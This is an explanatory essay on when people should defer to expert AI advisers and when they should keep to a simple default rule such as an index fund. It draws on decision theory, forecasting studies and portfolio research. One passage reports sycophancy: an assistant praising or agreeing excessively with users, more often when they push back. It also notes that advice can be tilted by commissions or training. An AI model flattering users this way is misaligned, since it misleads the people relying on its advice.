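# When to Ignore Expert AI Advice and Follow a Simple Default Policy

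## The choice between an expert adviser and a simple rule

People and institutions now often get advice from AI systems that know more about the subject than they do. They can follow the advice, check it before acting, or ignore it and keep to a simple rule they chose beforehand. Investors have long faced the same choice with human experts, and many have settled on the rule of buying an index fund, which holds a whole market in fixed proportions without selecting particular investments.

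Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, asked about 1,000 US adults to write the questions they would ask an AI system about spending and investing. The economists then sent those questions to GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, on behalf of simulated savers. One is 26, earns $68,810 a year, has saved $24,380, mostly in bonds, and asks where to put money now that interest rates are falling. GPT-5.2 recommended an emergency fund covering three to six months of essential spending, automatic investing every payday, and low-cost broad index funds for money that could stay invested for at least five years.

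In that case the adviser and the rule agree, and the saver has little to decide. Older models gave riskier answers. In *Biased echoes*, Winder, Hildebrand and Hartmann (2025) asked ChatGPT 3.5, Copilot and Gemini how to invest $10,000, varying the investor's age and appetite for risk. The resulting portfolios carried extra risk on all five of the study's measures: concentration in the United States, concentration in single sectors, trend chasing, the share in actively managed assets, and fees. A saver who receives a portfolio like that, with a dollar amount for each named product, has to choose between it and the index fund.

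### Four terms and three options

The saver is the *principal*, the person or institution that must decide and bears the result. The *adviser* is whoever recommends an action to the principal, here usually an AI system. A *default policy* is a simple rule for what to do in the ordinary case, fixed before the principal hears any advice. *Deference* means doing what the adviser recommends without judging the reasons oneself. A saver who buys an index fund only because the assistant recommended it has deferred, while one who buys the same fund under a rule written down last year has not.

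Following the advice is quick, and it passes on all of the adviser's knowledge along with all of its mistakes.

Checking first means finding independent support for the advice before acting on it. Andrew Lo, a finance professor at MIT, recommends a version of this in an interview with MIT CSAIL, the university's computer science laboratory. He advises people to use current models to frame questions, map the options and prepare for a talk with a human adviser, but not to act directly on the output. Taha Choukhmane, one of the economists behind the savings study, gave similar advice to Morga (2026), in *20% of Americans are already using AI for financial advice*. He suggested having the AI system explain concepts and asking it for references to trusted sources. Checking takes time and sometimes means paying a professional. It also requires a competent source to check against, which the principal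 may not have.

Ignoring the advice means applying the default policy whatever the adviser recommends. The principal loses any good the advice would have done, but needs no skill at judging advice and pays nothing for it. A principal can think highly of an adviser and still ignore it, just as an investor can hold an index fund while believing that some fund managers know far more about companies than she does.

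### Why greater expertise does not settle the matter

Knowing more does not by itself make an adviser worth deferring to. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) works out what would have to be true for deferring to a better-informed adviser to be the right choice in general. In one of its examples, put here in a saver's terms, the principal thinks shares and bonds are equally likely to do better next year. She can bet on either, winning 1 if right and losing 1 if wrong, so if she chooses alone she can expect 0. The adviser puts 80% on shares if shares are in fact going to win, and 90% on bonds if bonds are. It therefore always picks the winner, and deferring is worth 1. If the adviser also earns a large commission on shares, its forecasts are as good as before, but it recommends shares every time, and the principal can again expect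 0.

The general condition for deferring on every possible decision is called total trust. Whenever the principal learns that the adviser expects some quantity X to be at least t, the principal must expect at least t as well:

$$\mathbb{E}_{principal}[X \mid \mathbb{E}_{adviser}(X) \geq t] \geq t$$

for every X and every t. For a principal and an adviser with the same goals, this is exactly the condition under which deferring never looks worse than choosing for oneself. If their goals may differ, the requirement is harsher still: on learning what the adviser believes and wants, the principal would have to come round to its preferences across the whole range of decisions. Few real advisers could pass. The bar drops a long way, however, once the question is one kind of decision instead of all of them. As Herrmann and colleagues point out, many people sensibly leave their investments to an adviser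 whose fees they would rather not pay, because the adviser's competence is worth more than the fees. So expertise is a real argument for deferring, but it has to be weighed against other things.

The choice depends partly on whether the principal can judge the advice at all. Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, made up 1,000 client profiles in which age, income, savings and other facts varied almost independently. They had four GPT models build a portfolio for each client from the same 20 products, then fitted a simple statistical model to see which facts had affected the allocations. Across most of the models, the client's self-reported tolerance for risk accounted for 57% to 88% of the predictive weight, and income hardly mattered. GPT-5.4, the most capable of the four, spread the weight more evenly. The study shows that the advice was less personal than it looked. It does not show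 that the portfolios were bad, since reasonable advisers disagree about the right portfolio for a given client. A client could not have discovered the lack of personalization from a single answer, because the pattern appears only across hundreds of them.

The adviser's aims may also differ from the principal's, which economists call the principal-agent problem. In a 2021 Econlib article, Scott Sumner gives the example of a dentist who recommends a new crown, perhaps because the tooth needs one or perhaps because the dentist needs the income. An AI assistant usually earns no commission, but training can tilt its answers towards what users like to hear. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that its assistant, Claude, agreed or praised excessively in 9% of conversations in which people asked what to do in their own lives, and in 18% of those where the user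 pushed back. Another Claude model graded the conversations, so the exact rates deserve some caution, and the increase under pushback is more informative. The law also offers less protection with AI advice than with a human professional's. Certified financial planners have a legal duty to give the client the most fitting advice, and, as Morga notes, AI tools have no such duty.

The simple rule may already be nearly as good as the advice. The gain from deferring is how much better the principal would do with the advice than under the rule, less the cost of getting the advice. It is easy to mistakenly compare the advice with what people do when left alone. Choukhmane and colleagues found that following GPT-5.2 would give virtually all their simulated savers a cushion of more than $10,000 by age 30 and would bring nearly everyone into the stock market, mostly through diversified funds. That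 is a large improvement on how the survey respondents actually behaved, but a saver with the default policy "fill the emergency fund, then buy the index fund" would get much of the same improvement without asking anyone. The simulation also could not have shown an AI system beating the index by picking investments well, because the economists set the returns on individual shares and crypto so that neither could improve on a mix of bonds and the index.

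Much of the advice consisted of rules of thumb anyway, such as round-number savings rates and fixed withdrawals in retirement. A written rule could fix some of its weaknesses. For instance, GPT-5.2 mostly let portfolios drift with the market, and a rule such as "return to the chosen mix every January" would have corrected the drift.

All this assumes that the principal has a rule. Many people have none, and for someone with all their savings in a current account and no money for a human adviser, following a good AI assistant is probably better than changing nothing. A saver may well first hear of index funds from an assistant. In *AI financial advice is surprisingly good*, Choukhmane told Vereckey that the quality of the advice somewhat surprised the team, given the kind of questions people typed.

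### Two kinds of AI adviser

"AI" covers two different kinds of adviser. A *statistical predictor*, such as a credit-scoring model, is a formula or trained model that has been fitted to known outcomes and turns a fixed set of inputs into a forecast. A *language model*, such as Claude or ChatGPT, is trained on text and answers questions in words. It accepts whatever the user types and can give an overall verdict on almost anything, including questions whose answers nobody has ever scored.

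The strongest evidence for trusting machines over experts comes from many studies comparing clinical judgment, in which a doctor or interviewer combines the facts of a case in their head, with actuarial judgment, in which a fixed statistical formula combines them. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) describes the conditions of these comparisons: a small set of possible outcomes, machine-readable data, and scoring by the average over many cases. Predicting whether a prisoner will reoffend if released fits these conditions, but advising someone on whether to sell their house and go back to university does not. A language model that gives such advice is doing something closer to clinical judgment, even though it runs on a computer. The success of formulas is therefore not a reason to defer to a chatbot, nor are a chatbot's poor answers a reason to discard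 a well-tested formula.

In medicine, language models can be compared directly with fitted formulas because both can produce the same kind of forecast. In *Large Language Models are Approximate Survival Estimators*, Zambrano Chaves, Argaw and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol written descriptions of cancer patients and asked how long each would live. They compared its answers with those of random survival forests, statistical models trained separately for each cancer in each of two groups of patients. The language model's estimates of survival time were nearly as accurate as the forests', and for prostate cancer in one group its average error was smaller, at 5.5 years against 6.6. It was worse than the forests at ranking patients by risk, which is usually measured by the proportion of comparable pairs of patients put in the right order. Guessing scores 0.5 on this measure. For the same prostate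 patients, the language model scored 0.75 and the forest 0.82, and the forests scored higher for every cancer in both groups.

A patient asking "how long do I have?" might therefore get an adequate answer from a language model, while a hospital deciding whom to treat first would do better with the forest, if it has the records to train one. Many places lack those records, and a language model may be the only forecaster available there. Earlier language models did worse. Only one of the 15 in *REACT-LLM* (2025) beat traditional statistical models on any of seven clinical prediction tasks, and only on one measure. The language models usually fell short by 10–20%.

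### AI advisers in late 2026

The best language models now work at an expert level on many tasks, but their performance is uneven. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) judges Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 to be almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual work done on a computer. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI tested leading models on tasks from its own working week. The top scorers in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% on Epoch's marking scheme. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that in a later round, none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The two views are compatible, since a model can be expert at most parts of a job and still fall short on the whole. Mollick also remarks that the remaining gaps no longer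 come down to simple errors or invented facts, which is awkward for a principal because a layperson had some chance of catching those.

Estimates of how many people consult these systems vary with the question asked. In industry surveys that Choukhmane and colleagues cite, around half of US and UK adults use AI for financial guidance. Kemp's *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance* reports a much lower figure from a 2026 Gallup poll, in which 18% of Americans who had sought financial guidance in the past year, or roughly one in seven of all adults, had used AI. Gallup's sample was designed to represent the whole population, so its figure is the safer one for the United States. Only 3% of US adults had a great deal of confidence in AI's financial expertise. But people act on AI advice even when trust is low. In Canada, according to JD Power's *Financially Stressed Canadians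 Expect Banks to Provide Guidance but Turn to AI* (2026), 41% of AI users use it for financial advice, and 73% of those act on what they get.

### Older debates and the order of steps

Investing in index funds is the best-documented case of a simple rule competing with paid experts. The economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz argued in 1980 that market prices cannot reflect all available information if gathering it costs money. Similarly, a rule that relies on other people's checking stops working when nobody checks. In psychology, Paul Meehl made a direct test of experts against formulas famous in 1954, in which both are given the same cases and researchers count which is right more often.

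A principal can make the decision in steps. The first is to set the default policy before hearing the advice, because a rule chosen afterward is no longer independent of it. The principal then works out how much better than the default the advice would have to be to justify following it, and tests the adviser against a formula on cases with known outcomes. Index funds provide decades of evidence from this kind of comparison, made with real money. Next, the principal finds out whether anyone else is checking the adviser, and whether the adviser is more persuasive than it deserves to be or serves some interest of its own. After that, the principal decides who may depart from the rule and when. The principal considers large one-off decisions last, because there is no record of similar cases to score them against.

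## Setting the default before hearing the advice

A default policy is worth sticking to only if it does reasonably well on its own. Some very crude rules do, even on questions where experts and elaborate models do poorly. This is possible because forecasts can go wrong in different ways.

### Why a crude rule can win

Statisticians divide the average squared error of a forecasting rule into three parts. *Bias* comes from the shape of the rule, and would remain even if one could fit the rule to endless samples of past cases and average the forecasts. *Variance* comes from having only one sample. A rule with many adjustable numbers usually has more of it, because accidents in the data shift those numbers. *Irreducible noise* is the scatter in outcomes that no rule could predict from the available information. If $y$ is the outcome, $f$ its true average for cases of this kind, $\hat f$ the forecast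 and $\sigma^2$ the noise, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-\hat f)^2\big]=\big(\mathbb{E}[\hat f]-f\big)^2+\mathrm{Var}(\hat f)+\sigma^2$$

where the first term on the right is the squared bias and the second is the variance.

Suppose a saver wants to forecast next year's return on two funds. She doesn't know that their true average returns are 6% and 8%. Each fund's yearly return has a standard deviation of 20 points, the two funds' returns are independent, and she has 25 years of records for each. She could average each fund's returns separately, which gives an estimate with no bias but a variance of 400/25 = 16. Or she could pool all 50 yearly returns into one average and use it for both funds. The pooled average would be off by one point for each fund even with unlimited data, so its squared bias is 1, but its variance is only 400/50 = 8.

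| Rule | Years of records | Squared bias | Variance | Noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate averages | 25 | 0 | 16 | 400 | 416 |
| One shared average | 25 | 1 | 8 | 400 | 409 |
| Separate averages | 400 | 0 | 1 | 400 | 401 |
| One shared average | 400 | 1 | 0.5 | 400 | 401.5 |

With 25 years of records, the shared average is more accurate than separate averages, even though it treats two different funds as identical. Separate averages become more accurate only after 200 years. The noise also limits what any adviser could add, because someone who knew both true averages exactly would still have an error of 400.

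Counting a model's adjustable numbers is no longer a safe way to judge its variance. Some modern models have far more of them than data points and still predict well, which statisticians call benign overfitting. *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested for this effect in stock-market returns, using up to 12,000 generated variables and as little as 12 months of data. The error rose steeply as the number of variables approached the number of months, then fell again as more were added, so a very large model can keep its variance under control. But even the largest models did no better than the historical average return. The paper also proves that when the variables carry no signal, the best possible fit shrinks all their weights to zero and leaves just the average.

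### Equal weights

The classic evidence for crude rules comes from psychology. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) examined formulas that predict an outcome by multiplying several variables by weights and adding the results. A proper linear model uses weights fitted to known outcomes, while an improper one uses weights chosen some other way, such as making them all equal.

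The table gives the correlation between prediction and outcome (1 is perfect, 0 is useless) for four of the tasks he reviewed. The judges were clinical psychologists in the first task, graduate students in the next two and an admissions committee in the last.

| Task | Judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
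| Student grades, judges in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Student grades, judges in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

For the random weights, Dawes and his colleague Corrigan decided only whether each variable counted for or against the outcome, and chose the size of its weight at random. They averaged the results of 10,000 such formulas for each task, and these averages matched or beat the judges. Equal weights did better still, and beat fitted weights in three of the four tasks.

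Fitted weights beat equal weights only in the psychiatric study, which had the most data. It had 861 patients and 11 test scores, or about 78 patients per score, while the grade studies had 90 students and 10 variables, or 9 students per variable. Dawes's rule of thumb is that fitted weights need 15 to 20 cases per variable before they overtake equal ones. Equal weights lose little accuracy because a weighted sum is not very sensitive to its weights. If X and Y are unrelated, for example, X + 2Y and 2X + Y still correlate at 0.80.

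The committee's 0.19 is based on only 23 students, and no method predicted outcomes very well in any of the four tasks. The formulas also relied on experts, who chose the variables and decided whether each one should raise or lower the score. According to Dawes, experts are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining what they find. A principal can therefore ask an expert which facts matter and use a formula to combine them.

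### Equal splits

Investing is a harsher test because the theory of how to combine assets is so well developed. Harry Markowitz showed in 1952 how to find the portfolio with the best balance of return and risk, given each asset's expected return and the way the assets move together. But an investor has to estimate all those inputs, while splitting the money equally requires no estimates. For 25 assets, there are 350 inputs: 25 expected returns, 25 variances and 300 covariances.

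In *1/N*, DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2006) compared the equal split with 14 optimising models on seven sets of monthly returns. Each month they set each model's weights from the previous 120 months of data and recorded the return in the following month. They judged performance mainly by the Sharpe ratio, the return above the safe rate divided by its volatility. No model was consistently better than the equal split. On a set of US industry sectors, the ideal portfolio chosen with hindsight had a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.38, twice the equal split's 0.19. The basic Markowitz model, with its weights set in advance, had a ratio of only 0.08.

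To explain the gap, the economists imagine two assets that each return 8% a year on average, with a volatility of 20% and a correlation of 0.99. The best portfolio holds half in each. But the optimiser treats small estimation errors as real opportunities, so an investor who mistakenly puts the first asset's return at 9% would be advised to hold 635% of her wealth in it and bet 535% against the other. They calculate that the basic model would need more than 3,000 months (250 years) of data to beat the equal split with 25 assets, and more than 6,000 months (500 years) with 50. *Optimal versus naive diversification*, the version published in 2009, gives similar figures for the refined models.

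They also say that optimising should win when the record is long, the assets are few, and the best portfolio is much better than an equal one. Later work has found some cases where it did. *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) combined 13 forecasts of US share returns. A blend that leaned heavily towards equal weights did best one month ahead, but a version of fitted weights did best at one and two years ahead. In *Designing Agentic AI-Based Screening for Portfolio Investment* (2026), 10 of 15 optimised portfolios beat an equal split between October 2021 and April 2024. The study formally tested the AI-agent portfolio and found a p-value of 0.067, which is suggestive at best after two and a half years in one market.

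An equal split also depends heavily on which funds are on offer. On a platform with nine share funds and one bond fund, it puts 90% of the money in shares. DeMiguel and his co-authors use the rule as a benchmark for more sophisticated methods and explicitly do not recommend it as a strategy. An index fund avoids the same estimates as an equal split because it takes its weights from market prices.

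### More data than anyone could use

Some predictions stay poor even with plenty of data. In *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) describe the Fragile Families Challenge, a contest they ran using data from a study that had followed children born in large US cities around 2000. Entrants received 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, covering birth to age nine. For half the families, they also saw six outcomes at age 15, including school grades, eviction and a parent's layoff. They had to predict the same outcomes for families whose outcomes they had not seen.

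The organisers scored the 160 valid entries on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting the average for everyone. The best entries reached about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A benchmark model with only four variables did almost as well as the winners and better than many of the entries. Three of the variables were the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education at the child's birth, and the fourth was the outcome itself, or something close to it, measured at age nine.

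The contest closed in 2017, so it did not test today's models. Still, the entries' predictions were much closer to one another than to the actual outcomes, even though the teams used many different methods. This suggests that the data limited accuracy more than the methods did, and a better model would not remove that limit.

A complex model can also fail because conditions change. Google Flu Trends, launched in 2008, estimated the share of US doctor visits due to flu from 45 variables that its engineers had picked from 50 million search queries. It missed the swine flu outbreak of 2009. Google enlarged the model to about 160 variables, and it then overestimated flu in 100 of 108 weeks. *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* (Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues, 2022) compared the model's whole record, from 2007 to 2015, with a rule that repeats the latest figure from the US Centers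 for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The simple rule was off by 0.20 percentage points on average, and Google's model by 0.38. The CDC later revises its figures, but the simple rule still had the smaller error when the first published figures were used, at 0.27 points against 0.42.

The winning rule worked well because flu changes little from one week to the next, and because the CDC kept counting cases. Simplicity alone doesn't explain the result, since an equally simple rule, "repeat the figure from a year ago", was off by 0.73 points, nearly twice as much as Google's model.

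### Where learned models win: the weather

Weather forecasting is the main counterexample. For decades, forecasters solved the equations of the atmosphere on supercomputers, and their forecasts were already far better than a rule such as "tomorrow will be like today". AI models instead learn from past weather how one state of the atmosphere leads to the next. Lee (2026) collects the main results in *AI 기상예측 모델, 슈퍼컴퓨터 예보를 넘어섰나*. In 2023, Google DeepMind's GraphCast beat the leading European physics model on more than 90% of 1,380 measures. A year later, the company's GenCast beat the European ensemble, a set of parallel forecasts that shows the range of likely weather, on 97.2% of 1,320 measures. The US weather agency, NOAA, put its own AI model into service in December 2025. It produces a 16-day forecast in about 40 minutes, using 0.3% of the computing that the agency's physics model needs.

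Google DeepMind ran the GraphCast and GenCast comparisons itself, but outsiders have since reached similar conclusions about hurricanes. *實測 Google 颶風 AI 模型 美大學研究證實預測力超越官方* (商傳媒, 2026) reports that University at Albany researchers checked one of the company's models against 385 tropical cyclones from 2022 to 2026. The model beat NOAA's hurricane model at every range from one to five days, and beyond the first day it was about as accurate as professional forecasters. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's live storm track forecasts were more accurate than the US National Hurricane Center's official ones for the second season running.

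AI weather models now compete mostly with each other. *WeatherNext 3* (2026) describes Google's newest system. In a six-week trial last summer, its forecasts up to a week ahead beat those of the European AI ensemble by roughly 10% on upper-atmosphere measures.

The AI models' lead does not extend to all weather. The Albany team found that the hurricane model tends to underestimate how strong a storm will become. Lee also describes a May 2026 study in which the European physics model consistently beat three AI models, including GraphCast, on record-breaking heat, cold and wind. *Beyond the record* (2026) notes that this finding applies to AI models that issue a single forecast, and that AI ensembles are coming into use. *AIFS-SUBS* (2026) reports that the European AI model of that name only matched the physics model on forecasts several weeks ahead, in an evaluation from a forecasting contest.

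Whether an AI or a physics model forecasts better at a weather station varies by place. *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026) compared the European centre's AI and physics forecasts after correcting both for local conditions. For the next day's weather, the two differed clearly at only a quarter of stations under one of the methods, and the physics model did better at 71% of those. In the tropics, the AI model did better at every forecast range.

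### What separates the two groups

The amount of data matters mostly relative to how much a model has to estimate. Weather models learn from decades of global measurements, while a portfolio optimiser gets 120 monthly returns per asset, which are mostly noise. The same contrast can appear within one field, since a weather model that learns from the past has few or no examples of record-breaking heat.

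Stability matters too, because a fitted model relies on old patterns continuing to hold. The physics of the atmosphere stays the same, while people's reasons for searching the web about flu change with the news. Katsikopoulos and colleagues call this the unstable-world principle: complex models do well in stable conditions, and simple rules do well when the future may differ from the past in unpredictable ways. They cite William Sherden's review, which found a similar pattern in economics. Professional forecasts beat simple rules for government spending, which is steady, but lost to them for interest rates, which are volatile. For economic growth, the two were about equal.

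The last difference is feedback. A forecaster learns within days whether a storm went where the model predicted, and can then correct the model or stop using it. The Fragile Families teams were predicting events up to six years away, and a person deciding whether to change careers may never find out how the alternative would have gone.

Before consulting an adviser, a principal can check whether data are plentiful, conditions are stable and feedback is quick. If so, the better default may be a learned model with a good public record, such as the national weather forecast. Otherwise a crude rule is the safer start. For a language model, the number of scored outcomes of the relevant kind that its advice reflects matters more than the amount of text it was trained on. More text would not help much, for example, in predicting which funds will do best next year.

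### Choosing and writing the rule

The principal should write the rule down before asking for advice on the case. A college with 100 places might write: "Convert each applicant's grades, test score and school rating to a common scale, add them up, and admit the top 100." Without a common scale, a test marked out of 800 would far outweigh a grade average that runs from 0 to 4. Equal weights are a sensible start unless the college has known results for at least 15 or 20 past students per variable. The college should also record how it will measure success and when it will review the rule. An AI assistant can help draft the rule, but a rule that came from the assistant is a weak benchmark for the assistant's later advice until the college has tested the rule on real outcomes.

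A good default is also easy to apply and check. Two clerks applying the college's rule separately should produce the same list, and an applicant could recalculate her own score. Using the latest flu figure as the forecast requires only one number, which anyone can look up. Google never published the search terms its flu model used, so outsiders could not work out why it was failing.

The next step is to compare the rule with the *base rate*, which is how often the outcome occurs across all similar cases. If 5 families in 100 face eviction, forecasting "no eviction" for everyone is right 95% of the time, and a more elaborate rule that is right 93% of the time does worse. The percentage of correct forecasts can mislead, though, because a housing charity cannot use a forecast that picks out nobody. It would do better to count how many of the 50 families its rule ranks as most at risk do face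 eviction, and compare that with the two or three it would find by choosing 50 at random. Salganik and colleagues similarly recommend that, before adopting a complex model, governments check whether it beats simple models or experts in that setting and whether the improvement justifies the cost. The check should use cases that played no part in setting the rule.

People often treat whatever they already do as the default, but they may never have tested the habit this way. The 26-year-old saver, for example, may have no reason for keeping most of her money in bonds. Dawes describes a dispute in Denver in the 1970s over which bullets the police should carry. The policymakers could not agree on how to weigh stopping power against the risks of serious injury and of harm to bystanders, so two researchers gave the three considerations equal weight and had ballistics experts rate the bullets on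 each. The city adopted the bullet they selected, which had more stopping power than the one the police were using and was less likely to injure people. Nobody had noticed that the existing bullet could be improved on both counts while the argument was about which side's bullet was best.

### When a default goes stale

A tested rule can stop working if the conditions that made it good change. The clearest sign is a run of errors in the same direction. A sound rule is sometimes too high and sometimes too low, whereas Google Flu Trends' estimates were too high in 100 out of 108 weeks. If errors are independent and equally likely to fall on either side, the chance that six in a row fall on the same side is 1 in 32. Such a run justifies reviewing the rule, but not abandoning it immediately. One bad result is very weak evidence that a rule has stopped working, particularly in a noisy field such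 as investing. To notice a run, the principal has to keep a record of what the rule predicted and what happened.

Splitting the record by period also helps, because a rule that stopped working long ago can still have a good overall average. One stock-market model that Guo and colleagues examined appeared to succeed before 1975 but failed afterwards. They found that its early forecasts had only tracked the historical average, so the early success was not evidence of skill.

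A default can become outdated without getting any worse, if the alternatives improve. "Follow the official storm track" is still a good rule for a coastal town, but for two seasons a publicly available AI model has been more accurate. The town would learn this from published accuracy scores, not from its own records. It should decide whether to change the rule during the scheduled review, when no storm is approaching and nobody is pressing for an exception.

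## Working out when advice is worth following

Once a principal has a default policy, she needs to decide only when the adviser recommends something different. She then has to weigh what she would gain if the advice is right against what she would lose if it is wrong.

### The threshold

Let $G$ be how much better off she would be than under the default if the advice is right, and $L$ how much worse off if it is wrong. Let $c$ be the cost of acting on the advice, such as a fee or the tax on selling a fund, which she pays either way. If $p$ is the chance that the advice is right, departing from the default gains her $pG-(1-p)L-c$ on average. That is more than zero when

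$$p>\frac{L+c}{G+L}$$

Suppose a saver holds an index fund, and an assistant recommends moving part of the money into shares of one company. She would be $2,000 better off if the assistant is right and $8,000 worse off if it is wrong, and the move costs nothing. G is $2,000 and L is $8,000, so she should follow the advice only if p, the probability that the assistant is right, is above 8,000/10,000, or 0.8. At p = 0.9 she gains $1,800 − $800 = $1,000 on average, and at p = 0.7 she loses $1,000 on average.

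| Stakes | G | L | c | p must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The saver's case | 2 | 8 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Equal gain and loss | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Large gain, small loss | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0.20 |
| The saver's case with a cost | 2 | 8 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Cost as large as the gain | 2 | 8 | 2 | 1.00 |
| Small gain, ruinous loss | 2 | 98 | 0 | 0.98 |

When acting costs nothing, the threshold depends only on the ratio of L to G. The adviser must be more reliable when the possible loss is large compared with the possible gain. Doubling both leaves the threshold unchanged, so having more money at stake doesn't by itself require a better adviser. Even a rather poor adviser can be worth following. If an assistant tells someone to have a mole examined, a false alarm wastes an afternoon, while a correct warning may save a life. At the stakes in the table's third row, such warnings are worth following even if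 they are wrong three times out of four.

In the formula, p is the chance that this recommendation to depart from the default is right, which can be much lower than the adviser's overall accuracy. Suppose departing would be better in 10 cases out of 100. The adviser recommends it in 9 of those 10, but also in 9 of the other 90. It is right in 90 cases out of 100, but only 9 of its 18 recommendations to depart are right, so p is 0.5 and the saver should keep her index fund.

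### Good's theorem

The formula applies to advice the principal has already heard, but she might also wonder whether to listen at all. In 1957 the philosopher A. J. Ayer asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less. Ten years later the statistician I. J. Good answered him by proving that, for someone who interprets it correctly, free information never lowers expected utility, which is the average of the possible payoffs, each weighted by its probability. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) reconstructs Good's argument step by step.

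Write $e_k$ for each thing the adviser might say, $a$ for each action open to the principal and $u(a)$ for its payoff. Then

$$\sum_k P(e_k)\,\max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a)\mid e_k]\;\ge\;\max_a \sum_k P(e_k)\,\mathbb{E}[u(a)\mid e_k]$$

On the left, she listens and then picks the best action given what she heard. On the right, she picks one action in advance and takes it regardless of what the adviser would say. The left side cannot be smaller, because a listener can take that same action after every message. It is larger if some message would change her mind. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this with taxation. A country that gives each state the tax system that suits it best must do at least as well as one with a single system for every state.

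They also apply the theorem to a racing tip. Suppose a woman can bet $1 at even odds on a horse called Red Rum, and she thinks it has a 50% chance of winning, so she would break even on average. A tipster forecasts a win half the time. The horse wins 70% of the races in which he forecasts a win and 30% of the others. If she bets only when he forecasts a win, she gains an average of 0.5 × (0.7 − 0.3), or 20 cents, per race. If his forecasts are worthless, she still breaks even on average.

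Now suppose the tipster is usually wrong, so the horse wins only 30% of the time when he forecasts a win and 70% of the time when he forecasts a loss. She still gains 20 cents by betting when he forecasts a loss, but she would lose 20 cents if she followed his forecasts. Good's theorem therefore supports listening to advice and then judging it, but not deferring to it.

Under the theorem, ignoring advice is justified only if one of the premises fails: getting the advice takes time or money, the principal misreads it, the adviser is strategic, or other people change their behavior because they know the principal listens to advice.

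### Advice that costs something

Advice is "free" in Good's sense only if getting it takes no money, time or other resources and means missing no other opportunities. A saver choosing between two nearly identical index funds has a good reason not to ask an assistant to compare them if the comparison would take an evening and save her only a few dollars a year.

Advice can also displace something more useful. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) gives the example of a doctor who can order tests before deciding whether to treat a patient. The patient has a severe illness with probability 0.1, a mild one with probability 0.3, and otherwise a condition that treatment makes worse. Treating is worth 3, 1 and −3 respectively, and not treating is worth 0. Without an AI system, the doctor orders tests, and the average result for her patients is 0.364. Subtracting 0.244 for the effort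 of testing leaves 0.120.

An AI system then tells her for certain whether each patient has the severe illness. She treats those who do, for an average result of 0.1 × 3 = 0.3. For the rest, treatment looks harmful on average, at 1/3 × 1 − 2/3 × 3 = −1.67, and more tests no longer seem worth the effort, so she stops testing and the mildly ill go untreated. After subtracting effort, she is better off than before, at 0.300 compared with 0.120, as expected from Good's theorem. But the patients' average result has fallen by 17.6%, even though the advice was always correct and she understood it.

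This matters when one person does the checking and another bears the result. A hospital that judges an AI system by how much doctors like it could miss the loss. But Chen and colleagues prove that correctly read advice cannot make the final choice worse when the world has only two relevant states, such as "ill" and "well".

### Advice the principal misreads

People often count the same evidence twice. Suppose a doctor thinks there is a 50% chance that her patient would do better on an unusual treatment. She then sees a scan result that is three times as likely if the unusual treatment is better than if it isn't, so her odds rise to 3 to 1, or 75%. An AI system that has read the same scan also estimates 75%. If she treats this estimate as new evidence, she multiplies her odds by three again and reaches 9 to 1, or 90%. With G = 2 and L = 8, the threshold for departing from the standard treatment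 is 80%, so she now departs from it. The evidence still supports only 75%, so this choice loses 0.5 on average. Without the AI system, she would have kept to the standard treatment and avoided that loss.

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, analyze this mistake of counting shared evidence twice, which psychologists call correlation neglect. They treat the benefit of AI advice as what it adds to the person's own knowledge minus a penalty for using it badly. Advice makes decisions worse when the penalty is larger than what the advice adds. How often that happens depends on how much evidence the person and the AI system share. If they share little, even a person who double-counts gains from the advice. If they share a moderate amount, advice from a weak system does harm, while advice from a strong one helps. If they share most of their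 evidence, the assisted person is never the best choice, and the decision should go to the person alone or, once the system is good enough, to the system alone. The model assumes that people never learn to allow for the overlap, so these conclusions may be too pessimistic for someone who has been warned about it.

Reacting too strongly to advice is worse than reacting too weakly. A principal underreacts if her new opinion lies between her old one and the one the advice justifies. Drawing on earlier proofs, Whitmeyer (2023) explains in *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* that someone who underreacts is on average never worse off than if she had heard nothing. Someone who overreacts can lose without limit, because there is always some decision with stakes high enough to make the mistake ruinous. In the doctor's case, underreacting would only mean keeping to the standard treatment too often.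 A principal who doubts her ability to weigh advice can therefore shift her opinion only part of the way, though she will miss some good opportunities.

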